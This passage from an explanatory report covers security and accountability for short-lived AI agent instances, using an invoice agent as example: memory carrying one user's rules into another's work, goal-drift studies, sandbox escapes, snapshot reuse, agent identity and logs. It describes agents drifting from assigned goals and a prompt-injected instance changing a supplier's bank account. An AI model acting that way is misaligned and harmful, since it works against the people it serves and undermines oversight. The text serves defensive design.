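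### Rules that were right for another job

Memory can also make an agent's answers wrong. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an agent applies one user's reasonable instruction to someone else's work. In the paper's example, a user asks how many patients there were last year and says "last year" means the past twelve months. The agent saves this definition. A later user who means the calendar year asks the same question and gets the wrong number. In the finance department, someone might ask for costs in whole euros for a slide, and the agent might later round the figures in a tax return.

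Yang, Li and colleagues wrote 34 such conventions and tested GPT-4o agents on two hospital databases and a simulated Slack workspace. The earlier user's convention changed the result in 60% and 71% of later runs on the databases and in 57% on Slack. They used only tasks that the agent completed correctly without the memory, so the memory caused the errors. The later tasks were all related to the convention, so the rates don't measure how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. On one of the databases, 98% of the failures were confident wrong answers, which users can't easily notice.

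Starting with an empty memory therefore fixes this kind of error, but starting with a cleaned-up summary is less reliable. Yang, Li and colleagues had a language model rewrite each interaction before saving it, keeping the facts and useful steps but dropping personal preferences and local rules. If the model could not separate the two, it saved nothing. On Slack, where the shared state was conversation, this reduced the error rate from 57% to 6%. On the databases, the rate fell only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41%. The agent also saved the code from its earlier solutions, which still contained the old rule. Rules about the whole method of working were the hardest to remove, because no single line of code contained them.

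Ding and colleagues describe two more ways in which stored summaries can cause mistakes, but do not measure either. An old summary may override newer evidence because the search ranks it higher. If a supplier changes its bank account in June, a summary from March can still lead the agent to the old account. An otherwise accurate summary may also omit the exact date or reference number that a later task needs.

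### Drift from the assigned goal

In goal drift, an agent gradually stops pursuing the goal in its instructions. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measured it with a simulated stock-trading job in which other goals competed with the assigned one. All the agents they tested drifted to some extent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could keep closely to its goal for up to 100,000 tokens (the pieces of words that models process), but GPT-4o mini drifted at every length tested. Agents drifted more after spending longer on a temporary goal. Drifting agents failed to sell the wrong stocks more often than they bought them.

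Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the job with newer models, though none from 2026. In the main test, the agent's instructions told it to maximise profit, while messages from clients and colleagues urged it to favour companies with low emissions. Drift at step $t$ was

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5 \times \frac{A_t - W_t}{T_t}$$

where $A_t$ is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, $W_t$ the money in stocks that work against it, and $T_t$ the total budget. An agent with everything in the right stocks scores 0, and one with 30% in the wrong stocks scores 0.3.

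Over 30 steps, GPT-4o mini drifted again, but GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed practically no drift. The older finding that all agents drift under this kind of pressure does not hold for these five models, at least over 30 steps.

The newer models did much worse when they continued an older model's work. Menon and colleagues gave each newer model one 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and asked it to continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

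A longer history made recovery harder. In another test, GPT-4o mini pursued low emissions as a temporary goal. Newer models replaced it ten steps after it should have returned to pursuing profit. After a 16-step temporary phase, GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. After a 32-step phase, only GPT-5.1 did.

The same models held to the goal when they started the job themselves, so a fresh instance that doesn't receive the old transcript should avoid much of this drift. But a new context would not have fixed everything in the experiment, because the models inherited GPT-4o mini's investments as well as its messages. After the 32-step phase, most of them put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they already held. Some of this may have been a misunderstanding, since in the main takeover test GPT-5-mini recovered consistently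 only when it was told explicitly that the budget included existing holdings. Similarly, a new invoice instance that finds a queue of badly scheduled payments may schedule the next payment correctly but leave the queue alone unless its task includes fixing it.

Menon and colleagues also switched the instructed goal from profit to low emissions halfway through a run, without changing the model. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. When a company changes its payment policy, it is therefore safer to start a new instance than to edit the instructions of one that has followed the old policy all week.

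### Faults present from the first step

Some faults can appear without a long history. In a separate test, Menon and colleagues put the profit goal in the system prompt and followed it with a user message asking for low emissions, with no earlier transcript or further pressure. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt in every run, but the Gemini 2.5 Flash models and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly did not. These models had resisted 30 steps of pressure in the main test, so a model that resists drift may still not put its standing instructions first. If an invoice agent has this weakness, each new instance will have it too.

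Agents can also misjudge private information without stored memory. Gupta and colleagues gave a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent all the facts in a scenario, with no stored memory. When it gathered material for the task, it included only 0.2% of the personal facts unrelated to the task, but 35.7% of the private details attached to facts it needed and 42.9% of the facts that looked relevant but should not have affected the decision. A new instance given the same facts would probably make the same mistakes.

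The dispatcher can prevent some of these disclosures by giving the instance less information. A purchasing instance that receives only a bill and its purchase order has no payroll data to reveal. When the instance does need sensitive material, a filter on its output can help, but it may also remove useful facts. With the PrivacyChecker filter, the single agent disclosed only 6% of the inappropriate facts, but it gathered 77.9% of the facts the task required, compared with 97.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol without a filter.

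## Creating and destroying the agent's computer

Building a new sandbox for every invoice instance is slow, and most of the ways old material gets into a supposedly new sandbox come from attempts to save time.

### Building a sandbox

On Linux, the usual sandbox is a container, a group of ordinary programs that can access only part of the machine. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TRENV-X*, measured how long each step of building one takes. Setting up a separate network took 80 milliseconds to 10 seconds. Assembling the files that the programs can access took 10 to 800 milliseconds, and limiting their use of processor and memory took 30 to 400 milliseconds. Loading the programming language, its libraries and the user's own code added more than 300 milliseconds. These times rise when many containers start at once, as they would if all the company's suppliers sent their bills on the last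 day of the month.

### Containers, gVisor and microVMs

All the containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs call whenever they open a file or use the network. A flaw in the kernel's code for handling these calls may let a program in one container take over the kernel, and with it the host machine and every other container. gVisor's *Security Model* cites Dirty Cow, a flaw that a program could exploit by opening a particular file and racing several threads against one another until it controlled a page of the system's memory.

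gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, puts a program called the Sentry between the container and the kernel. The Sentry handles the container's calls with its own code and passes none of them straight to the host, so a flaw in Linux's version of a call is unlikely to exist in the Sentry's version too. An attacker who takes over the Sentry can still make only a short list of calls to the host kernel, which by default excludes creating network sockets. Getting onto the host would therefore usually take a second flaw. The price is that some programs run more slowly.

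A microVM has its own kernel, and the processor keeps its memory separate from that of other microVMs on the same host. Code that takes over this kernel controls only that microVM. To get out, the code would have to exploit a flaw in the host software that runs the microVM and emulates its disk and network card. Such a flaw would expose the host and its other microVMs, just as a container escape would.

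Public cloud providers mostly use virtual machines because, according to Huang, Ma and colleagues, they are more secure. gVisor's developers dispute any simple ranking, because the code that imitates hardware can be more complex than an ordinary system call and mistakes in it are just as dangerous. Processor flaws can affect all three kinds of sandbox. One such flaw, L1TF, could expose a virtual machine's data to another using the same processor core. gVisor offers no general protection against such attacks and relies on the host's owner to install the manufacturer's fixes.

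Keeping an instance short-lived does little to prevent a sandbox escape. A program has less time to search for an unknown flaw, but it may need only seconds to exploit a known one, and an invoice instance runs for minutes. If the program gets onto the host, it keeps running after teardown deletes the sandbox.

In all three designs, whoever controls the host can also read the agent's memory. Confidential virtual machines prevent this with protections built into the processor, but *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) reports that one took about 18 seconds to boot. A confidential virtual machine also leaves the memory of the graphics processor, where the model runs, exposed. The paper's system, Omega, uses graphics processors with similar protection. It runs many agents in one confidential machine to avoid booting one for each agent, so it needs further barriers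 between them.

### What teardown deletes

In the older version of Cloudflare's sandbox service, stopping a container deletes its files, ends its processes and clears its command-line sessions and code interpreters, according to Cloudflare's *Sandbox lifecycle*. If a supplier's malicious attachment had made the invoice agent install a program that copies new bills to a stranger every midnight, stopping the container would delete the program, its schedule and any bills it had collected inside the sandbox. It would also erase passwords held in memory and any changes the attacker had made to the sandbox's ordinary tools.

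Teardown can't recall a message, reverse a ledger entry or cancel a credential that has already left the sandbox. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* warns that any code in a microVM can obtain the credentials for the agent's role, which is its set of AWS permissions, by calling an internal address. If the malicious attachment sent those credentials to its author, they would keep working until they expired or someone revoked them.

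Some companies therefore keep credentials out of the sandbox. Larsen Cundric, an engineer at Browser Use, writes that agents should have "nothing worth stealing and nothing worth preserving". His company runs millions of agents in microVMs without credentials and routes every outgoing call through a separate control system that holds the credentials. Cloudflare, like Anthropic, uses a proxy outside the sandbox to add the credential to each request. An attacker then can't steal the credential from the sandbox, but a prompt injection can still make the agent send harmful requests while the instance runs, and the proxy will add the credential to those as well.

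### Why build servers became single-use

Software companies had this problem years before they had agents. A build server compiles and tests a program each time someone changes its code. Many companies ran job after job on the same server because its tools and libraries were already installed, so anything one job left behind was still there for the next.

The attack on the software company SolarWinds, discovered in 2020, showed how much damage a program on a build server could do. The intruders' program waited until the server began compiling Orion, the company's network-management product. It then replaced one source file with a version containing a back door, and put the original back afterwards. SolarWinds distributed the altered product to thousands of customers as a normal update.

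In 2023, the security researchers Adnan Khan and John Stawinski showed that one job could tamper with later jobs on the build machines of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. They first submitted a fix for a typo. Once PyTorch had accepted it, they counted as contributors and could start build jobs without approval. Their next job left a program running on a machine that PyTorch reused, and the program collected credentials from later jobs. They could have used these credentials to alter PyTorch's published releases.

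Their program would have had no later jobs to watch if the machine had been destroyed after one job. GitHub's hosted build service works this way, with a new virtual machine for each job, and Cloudflare recommends a fresh sandbox for build and test work. The case for doing the same with agents is at least as strong, because PyTorch's machines ran code that strangers had submitted, and an invoice agent may write and run code because of something a stranger put in an email.

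A single-use machine would have been less certain to stop the SolarWinds attack, because intruders who controlled the company's network could have planted their program again or put it in the image used to start each new machine.

### Old material in a new sandbox

**Warm pools.** A provider can avoid the delay of starting a machine by having some ready in advance. This is harmless if the machines are unused, but "warm" also describes machines that have already done a job. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) describes both kinds in AWS Lambda, Amazon's service for running short functions. Lambda kept a small pool of unused microVMs to hide the 200 milliseconds needed to boot one. After a microVM had run a function, Lambda reused it for later calls to the same version of that function. If the company processed invoices in such a function, one supplier's bill could still be in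 a temporary folder when the next supplier's arrived.

Huang, Ma and colleagues went further and reused containers for different functions. Their system cleans a used container, keeps its network set-up and loads the next function's memory, usually in less than 10 milliseconds. They judged the network set-up safe to keep because it holds no data from the previous function's work. Such judgements may be right, but designers need to make one for every component they keep, and a mistake exposes one customer's work to another. For agents, they also let several instances share a browser. Together with other changes, this cut memory use by up to 61% compared with E2B, an existing sandbox service. But sharing a browser also means that a flaw in it could expose one agent's pages to another. A pool is safer if it contains only unused machines and the provider deletes each one after a single task.

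**Snapshots.** In experiments with Firecracker, the software AWS uses to run microVMs, restoring a snapshot took as little as 4 milliseconds. According to AWS's *Working with snapshots*, a snapshot includes the memory of every running process, the disk, and any open network connections. If the set-up code loaded a password before the snapshot was taken, the password is in the snapshot file and in every instance restored from it.

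Identical copies can also produce the same random numbers. Many programs take a random starting value from the operating system and calculate a long sequence of numbers from it. Two invoice instances restored with the same starting value can therefore choose the same encryption key or the same payment reference. Payment services often treat two requests with the same reference as one request sent twice, so one of two suppliers might never be paid. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* cites work by Ristenpart and Yilek, who exploited reused snapshots to successfully attack TLS 1.0, an old version of the encryption used for web traffic.

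The remedy is to create secrets and identifiers after the restore. AWS provides a start-up step for this and a modified version of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, that works safely with snapshots. Some virtual machines also have an identifier that changes with each clone or restore. UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* specifies how software can check this identifier and renew its random values. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* proposes letting programs mark passwords that must be in memory during set-up, so that the system wipes them before the snapshot.

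**Base images.** An image is the prepared set of files from which a new sandbox starts. If the image contains a malicious program, every new sandbox starts with a copy, and destroying the sandbox removes only that copy. In 2018 the security company Kromtech reported that 17 images on Docker Hub, a public collection, contained hidden programs for mining cryptocurrency. Users had downloaded these images more than five million times. A company can reduce the risk by building images from sources it trusts, checking them for known flaws and refusing any whose digital fingerprint has changed.

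When a customer supplies its own container image, AWS makes the customer responsible for rebuilding it with security updates. On the newer version of AgentCore, an update creates a new snapshot, but AWS says sessions that started from the old one can keep running on it for up to eight hours. If the company has just removed a compromised library from its invoice agent, it should therefore also stop the running sessions.

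**Cached dependencies.** Agents and build jobs often need the same software packages, so companies keep copies in a nearby cache. In December 2024, attackers used such a cache to get malicious code into Ultralytics, a popular package for image recognition. They got one automated job to put altered files in the project's build cache. Although a later job ran on a new machine, it restored those files from the cache and published a release that mined cryptocurrency on users' computers.

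The usual remedies are to let only trusted jobs write to the cache and to check each package against a known fingerprint before using it. A writable store can also become a channel between instances. This happened in 2026 at OpenAI, where supposedly isolated agents shared a package store.

**Mounted volumes.** A mounted volume is storage outside the sandbox that appears inside it as an ordinary folder. AgentCore's session storage, for example, holds up to 1 GB and lasts for 14 days without use, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports managed session storage* (2026). Other sessions can't reach it. Browser Use also gives each session a durable workspace of this kind, despite Cundric's slogan.

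AWS also offers file systems that many sessions can share. Its release notes recommend them for sharing skills and prompt templates, saving intermediate results, and letting several agents work on the same data. An invoice instance compromised by a prompt injection could change a shared template, and later instances would read the change as part of their instructions. This risk follows from the design, and the AWS documentation reports no case of it. Marking the template as read-only from inside the session wouldn't help. AgentCore's persistent file systems record such permissions but don't enforce them, because the agent is the only user of its microVM. The company needs to enforce the restriction outside the sandbox, or give each task its own folder and delete it afterwards.

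**Caches on the model's server.** The model usually runs on a different machine from the agent's sandbox, so destroying the sandbox doesn't clear anything stored on that machine. To save work, the server may keep its intermediate calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text, which makes the reply arrive sooner. An outsider may be able to send a guess and measure the delay to find out whether someone else recently sent the same text, such as a standard instruction that includes a customer's name.

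Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested commercial services for such timing differences and found seven that shared a cache among all their customers. Providers can prevent this by giving each customer a separate cache. The risk is to confidentiality. A cache that works correctly reuses a calculation only for identical text, so one instance can't use it to plant an instruction for another.

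### Sandboxes that stop, sleep and wake

AWS's Lambda MicroVMs, a separate service from AgentCore, can pause an agent's computer without erasing its contents. As on the newer version of AgentCore, each session or job gets a microVM restored from a snapshot. According to AWS's guide, the service can suspend an idle microVM and save its memory and disk. When a request arrives, the agent's programs continue from where they stopped. If the invoice agent has a supplier's bank details in memory at noon, they can still be there at five. Each microVM can last at most eight hours, including the time it is suspended.

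Cloudflare's announcement of the general availability of its sandbox service describes a sandbox as "a persistent, isolated environment". Software requests a sandbox by name, and the sandbox wakes when a request arrives. In the older version, only the name persists. After ten idle minutes the container stops and loses everything, and the next request under that name starts an empty one. Developers can turn off the time limit so that the container runs until they stop it. In the newer version, what Cloudflare calls a container is a microVM with its own kernel, according to Cloudflare's *Start a sandbox and run untrusted or generated code*. Developers can also save its files in a snapshot and restore them in a later container. The snapshot feature is in public beta.

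In the older version, a sandbox's name affects which tasks share files. If the dispatcher names each sandbox after the employee who handles the invoices, two invoices that arrive five minutes apart will share files, but two that arrive an hour apart will not. A company could easily miss this if it tested the system when few invoices were arriving. Cloudflare suggests basing names on the user, session or task. For invoices, the name should include the invoice number.

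The table shows what each event does to two of the four lifetimes, for an agent whose harness keeps the context inside the sandbox.

| Event | Context | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCore session stops | Ends | Ends, except for session storage |
| Lambda MicroVM is suspended | Continues | Continues, with memory and disk stored |
| Lambda MicroVM is terminated | Ends | Ends |
| Cloudflare container stops | Ends | Ends, except for files saved elsewhere |

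None of these events cancels a credential copied out of the sandbox or deletes a log stored elsewhere. The context can also survive them if the harness runs outside the sandbox, as in Anthropic's design.

The time limits are also a weak substitute for deliberately shutting down the sandbox. On Cloudflare, background programs keep running until the container stops, so a planted program could have ten more minutes after the invoice is finished. On AgentCore it might have longer. AWS says the service relies on the agent's code to report whether background work is still running, and a session reported as busy doesn't count as idle. Malicious code that had taken control of the agent could in principle keep reporting the session as busy until the eight-hour limit. The dispatcher can avoid both delays by ordering the shutdown itself as soon as it has the result.

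## Identifying an agent that exists for minutes

An agent instance that handles invoices may exist for only four minutes, but its entries stay in the accounting system. If one of them is wrong, someone has to find out which instance made it and on whose authority, which is hard if the instance never had its own identity.

### Five meanings of identity

"Which agent did this?" can be a question about any of five things.

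| Meaning | In the invoice example | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | A version of the model, which other companies also use | Until the provider retires it |
| The product | The company's "invoice agent", with its instructions and tools | Until the company replaces it |
| The instance | The run that started at 9:14 for one supplier's bill | Minutes |
| The person it acts for | The employee whose authority it uses | Years |
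| The credential | The token it presents to the accounting system | Minutes, or years for an old-style key |

*AI Identity* (2026) similarly distinguishes model, agent, workload and delegated identity. A workload is a running program, and one product may have thousands at once. Delegated identity, unlike the other three, is a grant that traces back to someone with legal standing, and a model, a product or an instance can hold one.

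An investigator usually needs several of these. A flaw in the weights can affect every company that uses the model, and a bad instruction can affect every run of the product, but a malicious email affects only the instances that read it. The credential is weak evidence on its own, because it shows only that someone had the token.

Companies can attach an agent's identity to the user, the agent or the task, according to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026). If the agent uses an employee's own login, the records don't separate the employee's work from the agent's. Giving the agent product its own identity fixes that, but all its instances share that identity. Only a short-lived identity for each task can separate one instance from another.

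### Two invoices and one service account

Suppose two instances start at 9:14, one for a paper supplier's bill and one for a courier's. Both log in to the accounting system as "invoice-service". At 9:16 the system records that invoice-service changed the paper supplier's bank account number.

The company would first suspect the instance handling the paper supplier's bill, but the one handling the courier's email could also be responsible, because that email may have contained a prompt injection aimed at the paper supplier. Both instances were running at 9:16, so nobody can tell from the time which one acted. If the company blocks the account to be safe, it stops both instances and any others that were working normally.

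*OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) describes the same problem in OAuth, the standard that lets an app use someone's account without their password. An agent platform registers once and runs all its instances under one client identifier. The services the platform calls receive only that identifier, so they can't set rules for one instance, trace its actions or stop it without stopping the others.

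### Giving each instance an identity

Identification starts when the dispatcher creates the instance and records its task and the person behind it. In a step called attestation, the platform then collects evidence of what is running, such as a signed statement from the processor or a record from the system that manages the containers. Unmitigated Risk's *From Persistent to Ephemeral* explains how the platform can tie other facts to this evidence, including the user, the session and the model. The platform computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of those facts and includes it in the data that the hardware signs. If someone later changes the user's name, the facts no longer match the signed hash.

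An identity authority checks the evidence against the company's policy and issues a document with a name, a cryptographic key and an expiry time. SPIFFE, a widely used standard for identifying running programs, works this way. When the software around the model connects to a service, it proves that it holds the matching private key. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) forbids giving the model itself any credentials.

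The instance also needs a record of whom it works for. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts this record in a separate delegation token, which lists the person, the task and an expiry time. Silverlock puts everything in one credential that means "this is agent X, acting for principal H, to do task T". The principal is the person or organisation whose authority the agent uses. If a supplier's email triggers the instance, the supplier can't be the principal. The principal is probably whoever approved the task template, perhaps a year earlier, and that name may be of little use to an investigator.

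A short-lived credential doesn't guarantee a separate identity. The sample SPIFFE name in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* ends in "agents/procurement", which describes a role. If forty procurement instances used it, they would have the same name in the records, even if each had its own key for a few minutes. Artis (2026), in *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards*, proposes a name that includes the task, the instance and the orchestrator (the program that started the instance), and that nobody reuses after the task.

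McGuinness similarly requires that the identifier stay the same for the instance's whole life, even if its key changes, and never pass to another instance. An issuer that gives one identifier to a pool of instances brings back the shared-account problem, and the service receiving the identifier can't detect this.

How much the identity proves also depends on who attests to it. The platform may vouch for its own instances, hardware may supply the evidence, or a separate organisation may check them. When the platform vouches for itself, a service has to trust the platform's claim about which model is running. A platform that switches models during a session should issue new evidence, but the service can't directly tell if the platform switches without doing so.

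None of this shows that an instance is behaving well. The courier's instance could pass every check and then obey the email, because attestation covers the software and the machine, and the injection arrives later as ordinary text. McGuinness therefore claims only that we can know which instance acted and stop it.

Issuing an identity for every task also makes daily work depend on the identity authority. In a comment on Unmitigated Risk's article, Mark Novak warned that the service checking the evidence would probably need "six-nines reliability", or about half a minute of downtime a year. If that service fails on the last day of the month, new invoice instances can't get credentials.

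### When one agent calls another

Suppose Maria in finance asks the invoice agent to settle a disputed bill. The invoice agent asks a payments agent for a refund, and the payments agent calls the bank. If the payments agent uses its own account, the bank's record identifies only the payments agent. The payments agent's record may identify only the invoice agent, and Maria's name may appear only in the invoice agent's context, which teardown has deleted.

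Token Exchange, an OAuth standard published in 2020, can prevent this. The payments agent exchanges the token it received for a new one that still identifies Maria as the person behind the request. The new token lists the payments agent as the current actor and the invoice instance, nested inside, as the previous one. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that recording this chain doesn't by itself reduce what each agent may do.

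McGuinness adds a requirement that every agent entering the chain present its own evidence. A compromised instance then can't hide by starting sub-agents, because its entry stays in their tokens. This holds only for steps that follow McGuinness's rules. If another company runs the payments agent, the result depends on what the two companies have agreed.

*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) takes almost the opposite approach and leaves the chain of callers out of the token. Agents sign each request with their own key. Earlier drafts included the chain, but Hardt removed it because the bank already knows who is calling and has no relationship with the agents further back. The chain would also show the bank which tools Maria uses. A "person server", a service that the person chooses to authorise agents on their behalf, keeps the chain instead. Sub-agents must get their tokens through their parent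 agent and can't start sub-agents of their own, so the person server can identify each one's parent.

Artis wants each step to carry a signed record of who authorised whom, so that any service can check the whole chain without contacting anyone. The bank could then investigate by itself, but it would learn about every agent involved. The bank learns less under Hardt's design, but it depends on the person server, which sees every request it authorises. Hardt acknowledges that an attacker who took over a person server could affect all the agents it manages. Artis's version seems better for an invoice agent working inside one company, since the employer already runs most of the services and has little to hide from them. The case for Hardt's is stronger when a private person's agent visits many unrelated businesses.

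Both designs are simplest when a task is for one person. Silverlock describes an agent in a shared channel that summarises a discussion using revenue data that Alice may see and Bob may not. If Bob then asks about the summary, a token that names only one person isn't enough to determine what the agent may tell him. Silverlock knows of no widely deployed system that handles this end to end, and suggests separating the work by person or limiting the agent to what both may see. Ephemeral instances make the first option easier because the dispatcher can start one for Alice and another for Bob, but the two would not share context.

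### The standards in late 2026

Companies can already use SPIFFE, Token Exchange and DPoP. DPoP, a 2023 standard, ties a token to a key so that a thief needs both. Its proof covers the request's type and address but not its contents, so it wouldn't prove which bank account number an instance sent. Most newer standards for agents are still drafts.

Much of the work takes place at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. Its WIMSE working group deals with the identity of running programs across different systems. According to slides from an IETF meeting in July 2026, the group's draft on workload credentials was in last call, a late stage of review. The minutes record that its authors hoped to finish before the next meeting, in San Francisco.

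The group has also adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, who work at AWS, OpenAI and Okta, among other companies. The draft describes how to combine existing standards, including the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, which lets services warn one another about security events. The proposals by McGuinness and Hardt remain individual drafts without a working group's backing. AAuth is changing quickly. Silverlock cited its ninth draft, from July, and Hardt had reached the eleventh by 25 September.

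There is disagreement over whether agents need new protocols. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, which sets out the view behind the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, argues that "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." This is persuasive for a company that wants to identify its own invoice instances. Hardt replies that workload identity operates within one organisation, and that an OAuth client identifier issued by one service means nothing to another. *AI Identity* likewise argues that the central gap in accountability is the lack of a deployed standard for checking chains of several agents. Existing standards therefore seem sufficient inside a company, but not for agents that cross between companies.

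Official guidance is also only starting to cover agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that SP 800-207, the US standards agency NIST's guide to networks that trust no one by default, covers users and devices. It therefore doesn't settle how to treat an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes a principle of traceable identity, which means it should be possible to establish which agent acted, for whom and with what authorisation. It also asks model developers to report significant changes to a model, so that the agents using it go through attestation again.

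### What teardown does to accountability

Deleting the sandbox can destroy the evidence as well as the threat. If a program hidden in the courier's attachment changed the bank details, an investigator can no longer examine the program or see why the model opened the attachment.

Signed requests can also stop being useful as proof. A service checks a signature using a public key that the agent's provider publishes. Hardt warns that providers replace these keys regularly, and that once an old key is gone, nobody can look it up to check the signature. A bank that wants proof a year later has to save the signed request, the key and the result of the check when the request arrives.

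An instance also has no reputation. If a human bookkeeper made three serious errors, a manager would start checking her work, but if an agent instance made them, the next instance would start with a clean record under a new identifier. Hardt attaches the history to the person, so a customer who changes agents keeps the same account and limits. When a person server is involved, the service an agent calls receives no identifier for the agent or its provider. Hardt intends this to prevent services from favouring particular products, but it also makes it harder for a bank to notice that one vendor's invoice agent causes most of its disputes.

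Banning an instance has only a brief effect. Artis's design can revoke one token, or everything belonging to an instance, a task or a chain of agents, in under thirty seconds. This may stop a payment in progress. But the instance that starts at 9:20 is just as vulnerable unless the company changes something that persists between instances, such as the task template, the model version or the contents of the mailbox.

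Per-instance records can help the company find the cause. If the twenty instances that misbehaved all read the courier's email, and those that didn't read it worked normally, the email is the likely cause. If the twenty read different emails but all ran on a model version installed on Tuesday, the company should look at the new version first.

### Logs kept outside the agent

To keep such records after teardown, the company needs a log written outside the agent. Silverlock's log draws on the harness, the network controls, and the components that issue credentials and check permissions. Each record includes the task, the principal, the current actor, the operation, the data or destination involved, and the outcome. It also distinguishes reading from creating, changing and deleting, since an agent that read ten thousand supplier records poses a different problem from one that altered them.

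An invented log for the two invoice instances might look like this.

| Time | Written by | Instance | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:14 | Dispatcher | A | Start paper supplier's bill, for Maria | Done |
| 9:14 | Dispatcher | B | Start courier's bill, for Maria | Done |
| 9:15 | Harness | B | Read courier's email | Allowed |
| 9:16 | Harness | B | Change paper supplier's bank account | Allowed |
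| 9:16 | Network control | B | Connect to unknown address | Refused |

Instance B made the change after reading the courier's email. Its final message might have described the bill as routine. The log also shows a second fault. The task concerned a courier's bill, but it had permission to change another supplier's bank details.

For calls between agents, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends recording identifiers for the current task, the task that called it, and the whole job. An investigator can then trace the refund from the bank back to Maria without guessing from times and amounts.

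The log also needs protection. Artis links each record to the previous one by a hash, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. An intruder who controlled the entire log could recalculate every hash, so an outside copy or timestamp is useful. Hardt suggests timestamps from an independent service for companies that need stronger proof.

### Gaps in the logs and risks to privacy

These logs cover only what passes through the controls. Silverlock lists encrypted traffic, activity outside the controlled paths and logging failures as gaps. The network control may record that instance B contacted a server without recording what B sent. If instance A changed a bank account because it misread a bill, the log would record a permitted change, just as it would for a correct one.

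The log may also omit why the instance acted. Artis keeps hashes of content and never stores prompts, model outputs or personal details. If the courier's email is still in the mailbox, its hash can confirm that this was the text instance B read, but a deleted email can't be recovered from the hash. Storing the full text would solve this, but the log would then hold suppliers' bank details, customers' addresses and anything else the agents had read.

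Even without the text, a log organised by principal can reveal a lot about people. Silverlock wants it to show "what has been done on behalf of this person", which an investigator needs to know. A manager could use the same search to see when Maria works, which disputes she handles and how often she asks for help. Short-lived identifiers offer some protection against such tracking. McGuinness recommends ending each identifier with its task, because a long-lived one builds up a history at every service the agent visits. A log that links all those identifiers to Maria removes much of that protection.

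Silverlock recommends limiting sensitive content, restricting who can read the log and setting a retention period. The right period depends on how long errors take to surface. A supplier might report a missing payment within three weeks, but an annual audit might find a false bank account eleven months later, after a 30-day log has expired. One compromise is to keep the records of actions until the audit is over, delete the full text of emails and prompts much sooner, and require a stated reason before anyone searches by an employee's name.

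## Permissions that end with the task

The log showed which instance had changed the paper supplier's bank account, but narrower permissions would have prevented the change.

### Least privilege and blast radius

Least privilege is an old rule of computer security. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, quoted in *SkillScope* (2026), wrote that every program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Most software does the same job every day, so an administrator can set its permissions once. An agent's job changes with each task, and *SkillScope* points out that the same action can be legitimate in one task and excessive in another. An agent may need to change a supplier's bank details when the supplier has switched banks, but not when the agent is paying a courier.

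A standing permission stays valid even when no task needs it. Companies tend to grant far more of these than anyone uses. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) cite one vendor's finding that accounts used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a study of 447,000 automated jobs on GitHub, 99.8% of which had more permissions than they needed.

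A permission can be too broad in several ways. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates which tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs them, what arguments the agent may give them, what data they return, and what authority the agent may pass to a sub-agent. Even permission to add a ledger entry is broad if the agent can choose any supplier and any amount.

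OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) distinguishes an agent's reachable surface, maximum completed effect and blast radius. The reachable surface is everything the agent can read, change or contact. The maximum completed effect is the most serious result it can produce before someone or something else has to decide. The blast radius is the harm that enforced controls still allow. Suppose an invoice agent can prepare payments of any size but needs approval above €500. The largest payment it can complete without approval is €500, but 200 such payments would add up to €100,000, so the company also needs a limit on the total.

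Limits on amounts don't cover everything either. In an example from OpenAI, a company's invoice agent detects that the document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep processing invoices. The vendor and amount may both be permitted, but renewing the subscription means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

### Making a task-scoped credential

In Silverlock's design, the dispatcher starts with the approved task template. The access engine, the component that decides what each run may do, keeps only those permissions in the template that the user also has. It then applies the limits on the agent service and the rules of the systems involved. If each source of permission is a set of allowed actions, the result is their intersection:

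$$C = T \cap U \cap S \cap P$$

$T$ is the template, $U$ the user's rights, $S$ the agent service's rights, and $P$ the actions that the resource owners and the organisation allow. Silverlock calls $C$ the capability ceiling. If the template allows the agent to read all purchase orders but Maria can see only marketing's, her instance can read only those. If Maria can change bank details but the template doesn't mention them, her instance can't change them.

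The platform then uses Token Exchange to swap the agent service's broad credential for a narrow token. *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines the exchange but doesn't guarantee that the new token will be narrow. Jones's draft of the standard explicitly leaves the meaning and security of the tokens out of scope, so a badly configured server could follow the standard and return a token as broad as the old one.

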